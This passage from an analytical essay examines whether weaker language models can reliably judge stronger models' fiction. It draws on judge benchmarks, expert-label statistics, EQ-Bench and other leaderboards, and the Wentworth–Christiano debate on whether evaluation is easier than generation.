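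Later tests gave more mixed results. Ahuja and colleagues had seven models play a game based on Dixit, in which one player gives a clue to a picture and scores only if some, but not all, of the other players identify it. The best clues are therefore subtle. GPT-5 scored highest at identifying other players' pictures but was poor at giving clues, since about 75% of its clues were obvious to everyone. Google's much smaller Gemma 3 27B scored highest for its clues but second-lowest for its guesses. GPT-5's results fit the optimists' view that a model can read better than it writes, while Gemma's fit the sceptics' view that a model can write things it doesn't understand. But most clues in the game were obvious, so guessing well didn't require much sensitivity to subtext.

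The wording of the question can also change what a judge appears to notice. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* had small models choose between a story and the same words in random order. Every judge reliably chose the story when asked which text was better. But when asked which was "more creative", every judge with assistant training failed the test, and one preferred the scrambled words 87% of the time. The models without assistant training passed with both wordings.

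### When the hidden quality decides

How much damage a blind spot does depends on how often it decides the comparison. Suppose that a judge picks the better story in 70% of ordinary pairs, but in only 20% of pairs where the difference lies in a quality it can't see. If h is the share of pairs of this kind, then

overall accuracy = 0.7 × (1 − h) + 0.2 × h = 0.7 − 0.5h

When h is 20%, the judge is right 60% of the time. At 40% it does no better than chance, and above that it does worse.

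The figure of 20% is a strong assumption. A judge that merely fails to see a quality has to guess, and guessing is right half the time. To do worse, it must mistake the quality for a fault, as when it penalises the ending with the two cups for its lack of stated emotion. The two kinds of blindness have very different consequences:

| Share of pairs decided by the hidden quality | Accuracy if the judge guesses on them | Accuracy if it mistakes the quality for a fault |
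|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 66% | 60% |
| 40% | 62% | 50% |
| 60% | 58% | 40% |

A judge that guesses is less useful, but it does no worse than chance. Sceptics make the more alarming claim that a weak judge makes good writing worse, which would require the judge to misread some qualities of the writing rather than just guess about them.

The share of hidden pairs probably rises as writers improve. Weak writers' stories differ in obvious ways, such as whether the plot makes sense. Once nearly every story is coherent, more of the remaining differences are in tone and implication. A judge's accuracy could then fall from 70% to below 50% even if the judge stayed the same, and a developer who had tested it only on weaker writers would have no warning.

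Extra comparisons then make the wrong ranking more likely, as with any consistent bias. If h is 50%, the judge is right 45% of the time. Even if the better writer wrote the better story on every prompt, the judge would rank the two writers in the wrong order about 84% of the time after 101 comparisons and 99.9% of the time after 1,001.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that 14 general-purpose models averaged 53.9% accuracy on subjective writing preferences. Under the assumptions above, this would mean that a hidden quality decides about a third of the pairs, though noise could produce the same average. A reward model with 7 billion parameters reached 81.8% on the English pairs, so size alone doesn't explain any ceiling for small models.

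### From blind spots to drift

Training scores each draft against others for the same prompt, so a judge that misreads a good quality as a flaw can make the writer produce less of it. If two of the eight drafts for a prompt end with restraint, and the judge scores both below the group's average, both get a negative advantage and the writer becomes less likely to end a story that way. After enough prompts, restrained endings become rare. The judge may then appear to improve, because the pairs it used to get wrong rarely occur.

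If the judge ignores endings altogether, its verdicts don't push the writer towards good or bad ones. Endings may still improve, because skills may develop together. A writer that learns to plot more tightly may also write better endings, since it learned about both from the same novels. Optimists hope that a strong model can learn more than its labeller knows in this way. The sceptics' argument is weakest here, because the judge's limits constrain the writer only if the qualities the judge misses don't improve along with the ones it notices.

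Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a case where a judge counts every improvement on its own answers as an error. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Two stronger models get the same 80 right and some others too, for a total of 85 for model A and 95 for model B. The judge marks both models against its own answers. It rejects A's 5 extra correct answers and accepts its 15 mistakes, for a score of 95. It rejects B's 15 extra correct answers and accepts its 5 mistakes, for a score of 85, so it ranks the better model below the worse one.

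A judge of fiction can score an ending highly even if it would not have written it, so the example doesn't fully apply. It applies to the extent that the judge gives stories higher scores for resembling what it would have written.

### How much expert labels can help

A developer who knows that a judge is biased could pay experts to measure the bias and then subtract it. Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how much expert work this saves. In their set-up, the developer wants to know a model's true average score, such as the share of comparisons in which experts prefer its story. Experts assess a small random sample, and the judge assesses that sample and a much larger one. The standard correction is

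estimate = judge's average on the large sample + average of (expert's score − judge's score) on the small sample

The second term removes the bias, but with few expert labels it is imprecise. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, no unbiased method can make each expert label worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without the judge. Dorner and colleagues then show that ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. The factor is therefore at most 2. A developer who would need 1,000 expert labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

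The judge usually reduces the number of expert labels needed by less than this. Suppose experts prefer a new writer's story in 70% of comparisons, and the judge agrees with them 70% of the time, whichever story they prefer. Then ρ² is about 0.14, and each expert label is worth only 1.16 labels without the judge. In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot responses, Dorner and colleagues found that this factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

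#### Whether the assumptions fit writing

The theorem assumes that each verdict is a yes or no, which suits pairwise comparisons of stories. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give graded scores, at least for the standard correction. The assumption of random sampling is realistic for a leaderboard, and choosing the examples more cleverly rarely exceeded the factor of two for the strongest models. The theorem also requires an unbiased estimate, which is more restrictive. A developer who only wants to push a writer in roughly the right direction can tolerate some bias, so the theorem limits evaluation more directly than it limits training.

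Comparing the judge's agreement with the model's success works poorly for writing. On a multiple-choice test, both figures measure accuracy on the same questions. A writer's score is a win rate, which depends on its opponents, so even an excellent writer wins only about half its comparisons against equally good writers. A judge that agrees with experts 60% of the time would exceed that win rate and break the theorem's condition, even though 60% is poor agreement.

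The general formula still applies in this case, and its result is no more favorable to the judge. When two writers are evenly matched and the judge is equally accurate whichever one is better, ρ equals twice the judge's accuracy minus 1. A judge with 60% accuracy makes each expert label worth 1.04 labels. To make each one worth more than two, the judge would have to agree with the experts on more than 85% of pairs.

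The theorem also assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task, which optimists deny. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that larger savings are possible where evaluation is much easier than the task, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. So the theorem doesn't settle whether a weak writer can be a good judge. It does show that, without a judge that agrees closely with experts, a developer still has to pay for nearly as many expert labels as before.

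*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting a judge for a known bias, such as a preference for long texts, works only when the favored feature has nothing to do with real quality. In one set of machine-written summaries, people gave longer summaries higher scores, and correcting for length made it harder to identify the best ones. Before correcting a fiction judge's preference for ornament, someone would have to decide how much of the ornament is good, and the judge lacks the taste to do that.

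### Whether checking is easier in general

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, rejects the optimists' general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. He argues that the intuition comes from a class of mathematical problems, known as NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. Outside that class, evaluation can be harder than generation. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Checking is harder because the checker can't choose to work only with programs they understand, as the writer can.

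In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, to this question. He points to the ordinary goods in his house, which have flaws that buyers routinely miss, partly because people without expertise don't know which questions to ask. A weak judge might ask whether an ending conveys emotion, when it would be better to ask whether the reader has already felt it.

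Optimists reply that nobody needs to check every possible program, because when it isn't obvious that a program will stop, a customer can reject it and ask for a simpler one. This is a good answer for software, where an obvious solution is often as useful as an obscure one. But for fiction, it supports the sceptics' point, because a judge that rejects every ending whose merit isn't obvious will end up with obvious endings.

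Another reply is that checking can be hard and still be easier than producing. Someone who can't see what is wrong with a keyboard would have even more trouble designing a better one. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't help a writer in training, which needs verdicts that are right more often than wrong on the stories it writes.

Optimists also note that a checker can have help. Leike observes that confirming a bug someone has pointed out is much easier than finding it. Similarly, even a weak judge might agree that the sentence about grief repeats what the two cups have already shown, once a critic points this out. Wentworth is doubtful and cites juries, which hear lawyers attack each other's arguments and still reach unreliable verdicts, though juries may be unreliable for other reasons.

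Wentworth adds that a lack of known counterexamples proves little, since people would mostly fail to notice flaws they can't verify. Optimists respond that we can test checkers on flaws that are increasingly hard to find, such as those that take an hour, ten hours or an expert, and see where the checkers begin to fail. A similar test for fiction could collect pairs of stories on which expert readers agree with one another but ordinary readers don't, and measure how often a judge picks the story the experts prefer.

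## How well model judges agree with readers and expert writers

Optimists and sceptics disagree first about whether a model that writes badly can still judge well. The most direct test is to give a judge pairs of stories that people have already compared and count how often it picks the one they preferred. On the three main benchmarks of this kind, small models trained on human preferences beat much larger models without that training.

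### Votes from Reddit readers

*LitBench* has 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories for training judges and 2,480 newer pairs for testing them, and it uses users' upvotes to measure preference. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the later story had more upvotes by a clear margin. The more popular story was also the longer one in 65% of those pairs, so they removed pairs until length did not predict which story had more upvotes.

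| Judge | Trained on story pairs? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | No | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 70% |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | 71% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 73% |
| Llama 8B reward model | Yes | 78% |

Without training, larger models generally judged better, though the pattern was uneven. With training, size mattered less. A second type of trained judge, which names the winner instead of scoring each story, also reached 78%, and versions with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. (Its accuracy fell to 72% when it gave its reasoning first.)

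The Llama reward model outputs a score rather than text, so it can't write a story, and the model it was built on writes far worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A judge therefore doesn't need to write well if it has been trained on enough human choices. But this is little evidence that a weak model can judge well without that training. The two smallest models were right on 58% and 60% of pairs without it, and developers who simply prompt a small model to judge stories are using it in that untrained form.

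Some of what the trained judges learned may also be specific to Reddit. To see which features won votes, the researchers fitted a simple model to interpretable features of the stories, and it predicted 61% of the results. Introspective protagonists and witty dialogue helped a story. Sustained first-person narration hurt it most, but this looks more like a preference of the forum than a fault in the writing.

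The researchers then tested their reward model on machine-written fiction. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the reward model picked the best and the worst for each prompt, and 46 crowd workers compared the two. The workers preferred the reward model's top pick 56.4% of the time. That is a small margin, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest to tell apart. An earlier version of *LitBench* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories. Both judges were much less accurate here than on the Reddit pairs, and a judge in a training run would see only machine-written stories.

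### Judges from 2026

Newer small judges have not outperformed LitBench's. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained judges with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 60,000 preference pairs from many fields, including some from LitBench. The judges reached 66% and 70% on LitBench's test pairs, and six existing reward models with 3 to 14 billion parameters scored between 57% and 70%. Training on general human preferences evidently helped less on this test than training focused on the forum votes LitBench uses.

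Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested larger models on a sample of the creative-writing pairs from *Beyond Correctness*. They showed each pair in both orders and recorded how often the verdict changed. A pair on which it changes counts as half right, so the accuracy on the other pairs follows from the two published figures:

accuracy on stable pairs = (overall accuracy − share that changed / 2) / (1 − share that changed)

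| Judge | Overall accuracy | Verdict changed with order | Accuracy on stable pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 64% | 21% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 43% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 56% | 11% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% | 55% |

Qwen3-32B, one of the least capable models here, came first and GPT-5.2 came last, though the sample is small enough that gaps of a few points could be chance. The judges also failed in different ways. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was often undecided, but it was right on 72% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same. Those were probably the easier pairs. Kimi-K2.6 rarely changed its verdict but was right only slightly more than half the time. It seems to have consistent preferences that differ from the annotators'.

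*Beyond Correctness* found that accuracy also depends heavily on genre. Individual models ranged from 18% in one genre to 92% in another, so a judge with a good average can still be wrong most of the time in a particular genre.

The skills of judging and producing are more closely correlated in fields with clearer standards. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found correlations between the two of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in general knowledge and 0.90 in programming. *InsightPro* (2026) found that models that produced better research ideas also judged them better. Its strongest judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of 0.59 with three human experts, who had a correlation of 0.57 with one another. Judges that strong may do better on fiction than the models in the table, but the results for research ideas may not carry over, because a judge can use reasoning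 to decide whether an experiment is sound, while its preference between two competent stories depends more on whose taste it has learned.

### The qualities judges miss

In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models the harder task of picking the best of four stories for each of 1,133 prompts. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o was right 66% of the time, Grok 3 62%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 57% and Qwen3-8B 54%. Most existing reward models scored below 35%, and several did worse than guessing.

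The benchmark sorts prompts by the quality that most distinguished the best story. All four of those general-purpose models did best where that quality was fluency, with scores from 60% to 73%. Gemini and Grok did worst on creativity, at 52% and 58%, and Qwen3-8B did worst on characterisation, at 47%. GPT-4o's lowest scores were for coherence and creativity, at 63% and 64%. Sceptics would predict roughly this pattern, since fluency is visible in any sentence, while characterisation emerges over a whole story. However, the sorting relied on scores from four other models, so "creativity" here partly means whatever those models score as creative.

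Existing judges did much worse on the 509 prompts where a person wrote the best story and models wrote the other three. One widely used scoring method found the best story 94% of the time when all four were machine-written, but 54% of the time when the best was human. The labels probably exaggerate this difference. Xia and colleagues presumed that the human story was best and asked annotators only to confirm it. For most of the all-machine prompts, the ranking began as the consensus of four models, which gave model judges an advantage.

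Xia and colleagues also trained their own reward models on about 100,000 pairs. The version built on Qwen3-8B reached 75%, up from 54% without training. Many of the training pairs set a human story against a version that a model had deliberately made worse, so the judge may have learned partly to recognise human prose. The stories it selected did vary more in sentence length than the ones people preferred.

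One experiment by Xia and colleagues comes close to the case of a weak judge and a strong writer. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, people ranked them, and several reward models each chose one. In head-to-head comparisons with other reward models, Xia and colleagues' judges made the worse choice less than 30% of the time. One of these judges was built on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from the same family as the writer. A weaker model can evidently help select a stronger model's best work, at least after learning from human preferences, but the experiment did not compare the judges with expert readers.

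### Expert writers as the reference standard

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, relied mainly on experts. Their Writing Quality Benchmark combines five datasets containing 4,729 comparisons. They also trained reward models on 1,000 machine-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, assuming that each edit was an improvement. The best of these uses ModernBERT, a model with under half a billion parameters that reads text but doesn't generate it. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same edits, reached at most 70%.

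| Dataset and what it compares | ModernBERT, trained on edits | OpenAI's o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Synthetic Mirror: human and machine writing | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| Art or Artifice: long stories by people and models | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| LAMP: machine drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Style Mimic: acclaimed authors and skilled imitators | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
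| LM Arena: machine responses, with crowd votes | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% |

Much of the small ModernBERT model's lead over o3 comes from Synthetic Mirror, where a judge can do well just by recognising machine writing. Pangram, a commercial AI detector that doesn't assess quality, scored 100% on it. Without that dataset, the averages are 67.9% for ModernBERT and 63.5% for o3. On Style Mimic, where people wrote both passages, the two models are level.

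The scores far below 50% support the sceptics' case more than those near 50%, because they suggest that the judge is misreading rather than guessing. GPT-4o preferred the machine's text in more than nine out of ten Synthetic Mirror pairs. In an example from Chakrabarty and colleagues, a model compares a restaurant scene by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux with a machine-written version. The machine's narrator describes "the precise moment when social class became visible to me", and the judge prefers that passage for its emotional depth, which is the same error as preferring the sentence about grief to the two cups.

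Giving GPT-4o five examples of expert preferences raised its score from 48% to 67% on Style Mimic and from 8% to 40% on Synthetic Mirror. Five examples are unlikely to teach a model to perceive new qualities in prose, so GPT-4o could probably already detect some of the differences but drew the wrong conclusion from them. If so, part of the apparent limit on its performance comes from its instructions.

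Chakrabarty and colleagues also asked nine professional writers to check the small judge's choices. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote drafts, versions of the same models produced 20 edits of each draft, and the judge picked the one it rated highest. The writers ranked that edit against a random edit and the original draft. The judge's pick had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the draft 2.26. The writers agreed with the judge 66% of the time. Agreement was 80% when the judge's scores differed by more than 3 points out of 10, but 55% when they differed by half a point or less, and many comparisons during training will be close.

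Judges trained on one group's preferences did poorly at predicting another's. *LitBench* reports that its reward model scored 78% on Reddit stories but only 48% on LAMP pairs and 47% on Art or Artifice pairs. The judge trained on expert edits did no better than chance on LM Arena's crowd votes. An accuracy figure therefore means little until a developer has decided whose taste the judge should match.

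### When readers disagree with each other

No judge can match every reader if the readers differ. Suppose that a share q of readers prefers the more popular story in a pair. Then

chance that two readers agree = q² + (1 − q)²

highest accuracy a judge can reach against one reader = q

The best possible judge always picks the more popular story, so it agrees with a random reader more often than two readers agree with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) illustrates this with research reports, where two experts agreed 58% of the time and a model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. This doesn't make the judge a better reader than the experts. If two experts agree 58% of the time, then by the formula even a perfect judge would agree with an individual expert at most 70% of the time. The study used only ten pairs, so the true figure for its judge could be from 54%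 to 80%.

Disagreement among readers can look like a judge ceiling. Imagine a judge that always identifies the more popular story 90% of the time, however close the readers' preferences are:

| Readers who prefer the more popular story | Two readers agree | Best possible accuracy | This judge's accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 74% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 66% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 58% |

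As writers improve and the choice becomes more a matter of taste, the judge's measured accuracy falls from 74% to 58%, even though it identifies the popular story as well as before. A developer who saw only the last column might conclude that the writer had become too good for the judge to evaluate.

Checking whether another judge does better on the same labels can help separate the two explanations. On LitBench, a trained judge reached 78%, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73% is not the highest score the labels allow. Noisy labels also can't fully explain the low scores that Chen and colleagues found, since a small reward model did far better on the original benchmark's English pairs. Either explanation is possible for LM Arena, where no judge reached 60%, and for LitBench's 56.4% on machine-written stories. Collecting several readers' verdicts on each pair would help to decide between them.

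#### Experts and novices

Psychologists, too, have long had to measure quality without a definition of it. In 1982, Teresa Amabile proposed the consensual assessment technique, in which people who know a field independently rate the same works without agreed criteria. A work counts as creative to the extent that they agree it is. *LitBench* cites Amabile's work as evidence that expert readers agree closely on prose and poetry.

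High agreement in this tradition usually describes the average of a group of raters, which is far more stable than one person's opinion. If r is the typical correlation between two raters, the standard formula for the reliability of an average of k raters is

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the scores of any two raters correlate at 0.3, the average of ten raters' scores has a reliability of 0.81. Experts can therefore disagree often about individual stories and still provide a sound reference standard when their scores are averaged. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) describes a similar pattern for a checklist of creative-writing tests, where raters agree moderately on each test and strongly on the total score.

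Averaging the ratings of more novices doesn't necessarily bring them closer to the experts' standard, because the average may settle on a different one. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared experts, crowd workers and two model judges on summaries. On coherence, consistency and relevance, both models agreed with the experts much more than the crowd's median rating did. The crowd workers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' most common score varied. A model judge may therefore be a better substitute for experts than untrained raters are, but this may not hold for stories, which, unlike summaries, have no source text to check them against.

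### Few stories beyond the judge's own ability

These benchmarks contain few stories that are clearly better than what the large general-purpose judges could write. The writers in LitBench are mostly hobbyists. Many of the stories in StoryAlign's benchmark come from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also appear there as judges. A developer can't tell from a high score how the judge would handle a writer well above its own level.

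The small trained judges often correctly rank stories they could never write. But their training labels came from people who could appreciate such stories. Sceptics worry about writing at a new level of quality, which nobody has labelled yet.

Style Mimic comes closest to testing a large judge on better writing than its own, because it compares work by award-winning authors with work by graduates and students of creative-writing programmes. OpenAI's o1 had the best score, 69%. That is well above chance, so these judges had some ability to rank literary prose, unless they recognised passages from published books.

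Chakrabarty and colleagues found a similar limit in their own judge. It had been trained only on machine-written paragraphs and experts' edits of them, and it didn't fully reward better human writing. They retrained it with an additional 180 paragraphs, given fixed high scores, by award-winning authors and by students who had published in literary magazines. It then gave passages by acclaimed authors a median of 8.9 out of 10, compared with 4.8 to 6.6 for passages that language models wrote from short prompts. The training data included paragraphs by five of those acclaimed authors, which makes the test easier. The retrained judge could assess a wider range of writing without a larger model, but only because prize juries and magazine editors had already decided that these writers were good.

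## How judge-run leaderboards behave near the top

Leaderboards test judges on the strongest writers, which benchmarks of story pairs rarely do. They also require less accuracy from the judge, because random errors average out over many comparisons. If judges can't distinguish between writers above a certain level, a leaderboard should separate weak writers clearly but give strong writers similar scores.

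### How EQ-Bench ranks writers

EQ-Bench tests language models by having other language models judge them. Its fiction leaderboard, Creative Writing, is in its third version. *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?* ("What is Creative Writing v3?"), a Japanese guide that quotes the project's documentation, explains how the ranking works.

The writer produces 96 texts, three for each of 32 prompts. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scores each text against a rubric to give the writer a rough starting rating. The judge then compares the writer's texts with those of models that have similar ratings. On each of nine criteria, such as originality, coherence and following the prompt, it names a winner and marks the margin with one to five plus signs. Glicko, a rating system related to Elo, turns the margins into a new rating. The process repeats until the rating settles, at a cost of about $10 per writer.

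EQ-Bench cuts every text to 4,000 characters so that length can't decide a comparison, and two of the nine criteria penalise showy vocabulary and gratuitous metaphor. The benchmark doesn't correct for a judge's preference for its own writing, which could help Claude models.

EQ-Bench rescales its ratings so that DeepSeek-R1 always has 1500 and the small Ministral 3B has 200. This keeps the ratings steady when new models join, but the usual conversion from Elo points to win rates no longer holds. On the conventional scale, a gap of 1,300 points would mean that Ministral wins about one match in 1,800.

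Top scores had already bunched together in the second version of the test, where, according to EQ-Bench, "the judge could no longer tell apart models around the top ability range". EQ-Bench responded with prompts that expose weaknesses, asking for humour, romance, physical movement through a space, or narration by an animal or object. Strong writers fail more visibly on these prompts, so their scores spread out again even though the judge is no more perceptive. The resulting ranking partly reflects which writers best handle tasks that models find difficult.

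### How Judgemark scores the judges

The project also ranks judges. In the original version of EQ-Bench's *Judgemark*, a judge scored texts by 19 models on 36 criteria, and its overall result was

Judgemark score = (Pearson correlation + Kendall correlation + F-statistic + standard deviation) / 4

with each part rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The correlations compare the judge's scores for the 19 models with the models' results on EQ-Bench's test of emotional intelligence and on a public voting site for chatbots. (Pearson's measure takes account of the size of the differences, and Kendall's only of the order.) The F-statistic is higher when scores differ a lot between models and little among one model's texts. The standard deviation measures how widely the judge spreads the models out.

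Half of this score therefore depends on how well a judge separates writers, even if it puts them in the wrong order. The other half compares the judge's order with results from tests of general chat and emotional intelligence, not with the judgments of fiction readers.

EQ-Bench has since revised Judgemark several times. Version 4, as adapted in the documentation of a small judge released in June 2026, scores only separation:

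separability = 100 × (0.5 × ω² + 0.5 × d) / 0.75

Here ω² (omega squared) is the share of the variation in ratings that depends on which model wrote the text. For two writers, Cliff's delta, d, is the chance that a random rating of the higher-rated one beats a random rating of the lower-rated one, minus the chance of the reverse. The d used here is the average over all pairs of writers. Both measure how consistently a judge separates the writers, so a judge that ranked stories purely by sentence length could score well, because each model has fairly stable habits.

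### A small judge ranks 101 writers

That judge, selfhypnosis-ai's *Qwen3.5-4B-Creative-Writing-Judge* (2026), has about 4 billion parameters and ranks 101 writers, most of them far larger. It reads two responses to a prompt, labelled A and B, and the ranking uses the probabilities it assigns to the two letters. It then reads them again in the opposite order, and the final verdict is the average:

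P(first story better) = ½ × [pA / (pA + pB) in the original order + pB / (pA + pB) in the swapped order]

The developer produced two rankings from these verdicts. The per-prompt ranking averages each writer's ratings from 32 separate five-round tournaments, one for each prompt. The pooled ranking comes from 20-round tournaments across all the prompts, repeated ten times with resampled prompts.

| Writer | Per-prompt rank | Per-prompt Elo | Pooled rank | Pooled Elo |
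|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 1231 | 6 | 1273 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2 | 1230 | 1 | 1294 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 3 | 1230 | 3 | 1284 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 1229 | 4 | 1279 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 | 1218 | 22 | 1232 |
| Nanbeige4-3B | 27 | 1215 | 15 | 1245 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 1212 | 38 | 1216 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 | 1205 | 47 | 1207 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 1174 | 92 | 1140 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96 | 1166 | 100 | 1095 |
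| Llama 3.2 1B | 101 | 1146 | 101 | 1042 |

Weak writers are clearly at the bottom of both rankings, but in the per-prompt ranking only 28 points separate first place from fiftieth. On the conventional Elo scale, the first writer would beat the fiftieth in 54% of matches.

But the per-prompt scale is compressed, because a rating can't move far in five rounds. Read the same way, the per-prompt ratings imply that Kimi K2.5 beats Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model from 2024, in only 62% of matches, which is hard to believe. In the longer pooled tournaments, the top fifty span 88 points and the whole field spans 252. The top fifty take up about a third of the range in both rankings, so the strong writers are bunched together, but much less than the 28-point span suggests.

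The exact order near the top means little. Pooled ratings vary by about 15 points depending on which prompts the tournament includes, while adjacent models in the top fifty are less than 2 points apart on average. selfhypnosis-ai's conclusion that a slightly different mix of prompts would not alter the leaderboard is fair for the broad order but not for individual places. For example, Nanbeige4-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, moves from 27th to 15th between the two rankings.

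#### Accuracy on close pairs

The judge's accuracy is about 78% overall, but 59.8% on 500 pairs chosen to be difficult, where the two texts had similar lengths and their reference scores differed by only 5 to 10 points. The difficult pairs were marked more strictly, since the judge had to choose the better text in both orders to be counted as right. Random guessing would achieve this only a quarter of the time. The judge chose the same text in both orders on 79.4% of these pairs. Counting the other pairs as half right would raise its accuracy to about 70%, so the real drop from 78% may be much smaller than it looks.

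Noise in the reference scores, which come from Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplemented by Claude Sonnet 4, may explain some of the rest. If Sonnet's scores are as noisy as Opus's were in Ye and Benton's experiment, the difference between two scores would have a standard deviation of 6 or 7 points. Many gaps of 5 to 10 points would then be due to chance, and no judge could predict them reliably.

Neither accuracy figure measures agreement with readers. A judge could match Sonnet perfectly and inherit all its mistakes.

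### Three explanations of a flat top

The top models may write alike. Developers train them on similar text with similar methods, and once every model writes competent stories, the remaining differences may be small.

The scale may also saturate. A rubric with a maximum of 10 leaves little room above a writer that averages 9, and a short tournament limits how far ratings can spread.

The remaining possibility, and the one sceptics expect, is that the writers differ but the judge can't detect the difference. The title of Ballon, Algaba and colleagues' 2026 paper, *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, gives this explanation.

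A leaderboard alone can't tell a weak judge from similar writers. If a judge identifies the story that readers prefer with probability a, whoever wrote it, then

judge's win rate − 50% = (2a − 1) × (readers' win rate − 50%)

Suppose readers prefer writer A's story to writer B's on 70% of prompts. A perfect judge would give A a lead of 147 Elo points. With a judge that is 60% accurate, A would win 54% of the time, for a lead of 28 points. A perfect judge would also give A a 28-point lead if readers preferred A's story on only 54% of prompts. If a judge is 78% accurate on weak writers and 60% accurate on strong ones, it will shrink the gaps at the top of the table more than those at the bottom, even if the real gaps are equal.

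Two further measurements would separate the explanations. Expert readers could compare the top writers' stories without knowing who wrote them. The same judge could also compare those stories in pairs over many more matches, so that neither a maximum score nor a short tournament limits the result.

| Reason for the flat top | Leading writer's win rate with experts | Leading writer's win rate with the same judge |
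|---|---|---|
| The writers are alike | Near 50% | Near 50% |
| The scale saturates | Well above 50% | Well above 50% |
| The judge misses the difference | Well above 50% | Near 50% or below |

The expert half of this test would not need to be large. With 100 pairs of stories, a win rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 70% from 54%. Each pair would need several readers, because differences in taste could also produce a result near 50%. The explanations can also be true together. The longer tournaments showed that the scale accounted for part of the compression in the small judge's ranking, but they can't show how much of the rest comes from the judge.

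#### Replacing scores with comparisons

Lech Mazur's short-story benchmark has changed in a way that addresses a saturated scale. In the original version, described in Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, each model wrote 500 stories of 400 to 500 words. Every story had to include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a setting and a motivation. Seven model judges scored the stories on 16 questions, and each model's result was its average score, from 0 to 10. The last leaderboard to use this method, from August 2025, covered 50 models.

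The benchmark now has judges compare pairs of stories written to the same requirements. A Thurstone model, which is similar to Bradley–Terry, turns the comparisons into ratings centred on zero. These ratings have no upper limit. But, as with Elo, adding a new model can change a writer's rating even though the writer's stories stay the same. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into an index of AI progress, stopped updating its record of Mazur's results.

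The switch also hides progress shared by every model. If all the models' stories improved equally, the average rating would still be zero. EQ-Bench avoids this by fixing the ratings of two older models, DeepSeek-R1 and Ministral 3B, as reference points, but the judge's accuracy still limits the comparison.

### What expert writers prefer

Surge AI's Hemingway-bench leaderboard is the closest published thing to the expert half of the test. Professional screenwriters, poets, copyeditors and other experienced writers made over 5,000 blind comparisons between models' responses. They gave each response an overall score and rated it on eight qualities, including creativity, coherence and humour. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took the top three places.

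Surge, which sells human evaluation, reports that EQ-Bench's judge agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. That figure is the lowest agreement Surge found, not the average, and the lowest result from several sets of texts will tend to look bad. Surge describes the judge as based on Claude 3.7, which is older than the Sonnet 4 in the Japanese guide. Hemingway-bench also includes emails and business documents, which EQ-Bench's fiction criteria don't suit.

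Surge's examples are more informative than the percentage. One prompt asked for a short story about moving from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. The model then ranked second on EQ-Bench wrote a story that had four metaphors in its first five sentences and ended years after college, when the narrator had a law degree. Several experts unanimously preferred Gemini 3 Flash's story, but EQ-Bench's judge preferred the second-ranked model's.

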